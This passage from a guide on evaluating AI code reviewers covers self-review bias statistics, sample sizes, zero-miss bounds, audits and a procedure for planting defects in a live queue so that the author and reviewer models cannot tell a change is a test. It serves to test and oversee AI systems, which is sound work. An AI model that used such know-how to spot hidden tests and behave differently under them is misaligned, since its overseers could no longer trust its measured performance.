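Here $a_i$ is the effect of the author and $r_j$ is the effect of the reviewer. $S_{ij}$ is 1 when the author and reviewer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the interaction between them. $u_d$ is high for defects that any reviewer would notice and low for subtle ones. A similar term for each repository can account for differences between projects.

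*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of model for AI graders in general, with an interaction term between the grader and the graded model to test for self-bias. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, have released software for fitting such models. Their worked examples use simulated data.

If two reviewers check code with the same defects, the team can estimate γ by hand. Each defect's difficulty term is the same for both reviewers, so it cancels when the team compares them on that defect. The estimate then depends only on the defects that exactly one reviewer found.

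| | Both found it | Only X | Only Y | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's defects | 90 | 24 | 63 | 63 |
| Y's defects | 102 | 45 | 36 | 57 |

On X's defects, the cross-model reviewer was the only one to find the defect 63 times and the same-model reviewer 24 times, a ratio of 2.63. On Y's defects, the counts are 45 and 36, a ratio of 1.25. Y is the better reviewer overall, which raises the first ratio and lowers the second by the same factor. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root removes this effect and gives 1.81, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.50. For a defect of given difficulty, the odds of detection are therefore 1.81 times as high when the reviewer isn't the model that wrote it, and γ is −0.59. Without the defect term, the estimate from the same data falls to 1.51, because averaging over easy and hard defects pulls the ratio toward 1.

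Dubois and colleagues also explain how to conclude that an effect is too small to matter. The analyst chooses a range around zero, commonly ±0.18 on this scale, and draws that conclusion if the whole interval lies inside it. When recall is near 57%, 0.18 corresponds to about 4 percentage points. The interval for γ in the example runs from −0.92 to −0.27, entirely outside the range.

### How many defects the test needs

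If each cell of the table has *n* independent defects and recall is about *R*, the variance of the same-model gap is roughly *R*(1 − *R*)/*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,R(1-R)}{\delta^2}$$

With a gap of 9 points and a recall of 57%, the team needs 7.84 × 0.245/0.0081, or roughly 240, defects in each cell. Recall has little effect on this number. If the reviewer found only a third of the defects, as the best systems tested by Pereira and colleagues did, the team would still need about 215. The gap matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number.

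If the number of defects is already fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the sample-size formula to calculate the smallest effect the test could detect, and then deciding whether the test is worth running.

| Defects per cell | Smallest detectable gap, different defects in each cell | Smallest detectable gap, reviewers share defects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 points | 15 points |
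| 100 | 14 points | 12 points |
| 240 | 9 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |

The last column assumes that the reviewers' results on the same defect have a correlation of 0.3, as in the example. Pairing then multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.3, which reduces 240 to about 170. It also halves the number of different defects the team has to collect, because the team tests both reviewers on the same ones.

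Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of defects required. Defects from one repository tend to be alike, so 12 of them provide less information than 12 from separate projects. With *m* defects per repository and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If *m* is 12 and ρ is 0.05, 240 becomes about 370. Analysts often overlook this kind of dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found standard errors from typical language model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. One remedy is to resample whole repositories instead of single defects when calculating confidence intervals.

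The software library *evalci* (2026) can run power calculations by simulation for two models that find the same items hard. It also adjusts significance tests for the number of comparisons, which matters when a team tries six reviewers and reports the best.

The reviews may be cheap. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost about 9 cents a review, so the 1,760 reviews in the invented example would cost about $170. At the $15 to $25 that Anthropic quotes for its multi-agent reviews, they would cost between $26,000 and $44,000. Confirming the defects will often cost more than the reviews.

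### When a reviewer misses nothing

Suppose the team also seeds 60 missing permission checks and reviewer Y catches them all. Its true miss rate on such defects may still be several percent. If the miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the 95% upper bound:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

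With 60 trials the bound is about 5%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300 defects without a single miss.

The trials have to be independent. If the team made its 60 defects by applying 20 ideas in three places each, the cautious choice for *n* is 20, and the bound is 14%. In a real example from Gao and colleagues, an executable check passed 1,877 programs, and none were faulty. Counting each program as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.16% on the error rate, but the programs came from only 30 tasks, and counting tasks gives a bound of 9.5%.

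### Seeding a live review queue

A test on copies of the code won't reveal problems that occur only in daily use, such as reviews that time out when the queue is long. A team can look for these by putting a few faulty changes into the live queue. The danger is greatest where the reviewer's approval is enough to merge, because a miss could put the planted defect into the product. The following procedure reduces the risk:

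1. Plant the defect in a copy of a sound change, and submit it under an ordinary branch name and account, so that nothing marks it as a test.
2. Enter the change in a register that neither the author model nor the reviewer model can read.
3. Add a merge check that the reviewer can't override. It refuses any change in the register, and refuses every change if it can't read the register. It should run only at the moment of merging, or its result could warn the reviewer.
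4. When the verdict arrives, or after a day at most, save it, close the pull request and delete the branch automatically.
5. Search the main branch and all open branches for the planted lines, in case an agent copied them or built on the change.

The team should first rehearse with a harmless edit and confirm that the merge check blocks it. Public repositories, and any that deploy code before it merges, are unsuitable. The team should tell colleagues that seeding takes place, because some will spend time on changes that aren't real, but should not tell them when. If no person takes part in the review, the team can connect the production reviewer to a private mirror of the repository, which is safer and provides almost as much information.

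### Incidents and random audits

Production incidents undercount the defects a reviewer missed, because many surface late or never. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews as well as the company's tests. The bug was released on March 26, 2026, and repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. Afterwards, Opus 4.7 found the bug in the original pull requests when it could read the other relevant repositories. Opus 4.6 did not find it, but one bug can't establish either model's recall.

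Suppose X reviews 1,000 of its own changes in the invented example, and 120 are faulty. It rejects 66 of the faulty changes and approves the other 54, along with 810 sound ones. If nine of the 54 cause incidents within three months, a team that counts only those nine as faulty will think that 1% of approved changes are faulty, when 6.3% are. The team will also think that X stopped 66 of 75 faulty changes (88%), when X stopped 66 of 120 (55%).

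Counting incidents can even reverse the ranking of two reviewers by how many defects they miss. Suppose 60% of missed crash bugs lead to an incident, but only 5% of missed bugs that make results subtly wrong do. A reviewer that misses 10 crash bugs and 44 subtle ones lets through 54 defects, which lead to about eight incidents. A reviewer that misses 20 crash bugs and 16 subtle ones lets through only 36 defects, but they lead to about 13 incidents.

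A random audit corrects this by checking approved changes whether or not anything has gone wrong. The auditors need more than a second AI review, for instance extra tests and a person who knows the system. Suppose they examine 200 of the 864 approved changes and find 12 faulty. That rate is 6%, with an interval from 3.5% to 10.2%, and it implies about 52 faulty changes among all 864. If the team also checks the 136 rejected changes and confirms that 66 are faulty, the estimated total is 118 faulty changes. The estimated false approval rate is then 52 out of 118, or 44%, close to the true 45%.

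The team can audit risky code more heavily if it weights the results. For example, if it randomly audits half of the risky changes and one in twenty of the others, each faulty change it finds counts as two in the first group and twenty in the second. Auditors miss defects too, so the estimate is likely to be low. The team can gauge roughly how low by including a few changes with known defects in the audit.

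### When to measure again, and what the results can decide

The rates can change while both model names stay the same. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, then reversed this on April 7 after complaints. On April 16 it added a system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages, then withdrew it four days later when broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each of these changes would have altered the author or reviewer for a team that relied on the defaults.

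The organization should repeat the measurement when either model's version, effort, prompt, tools or access to other repositories changes. It should also do so when the author starts on a new language or kind of code, or when the project's tests improve, because different defects will then reach the reviewer.

Between full measurements, the team can rerun the reviewer every week on a small fixed set of defects. With 60 defects and a correlation of 0.7 between runs, this will reliably detect only drops in recall of about 14 points or more. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 1,300 defects.

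Before repeating the measurement after an upgrade, the team should decide how large a change it would tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. A non-significant difference alone doesn't show that the old figures still hold. Shen and colleagues allowed medium effort to accept up to 15 points more wrong patches than high effort. For Opus 5.5, the difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 10.8, so medium effort met the limit. For Sonnet 5.5, the interval reached 23.4, so the result was inconclusive.

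In the invented example, the results are strong enough to choose a reviewer for X's code. Y's recall on that code is 16 points higher than X's, with an interval from 9 to 24, so the team should use Y if it can accept the extra false rejections. For Y's code, the difference is 4 points and the interval includes zero, so the team can choose based on cost and speed. Whether Y's approval alone should be enough to merge X's changes depends on the code. A fault in one of every 22 approved changes may be tolerable in an internal dashboard, but probably not in a payment system.
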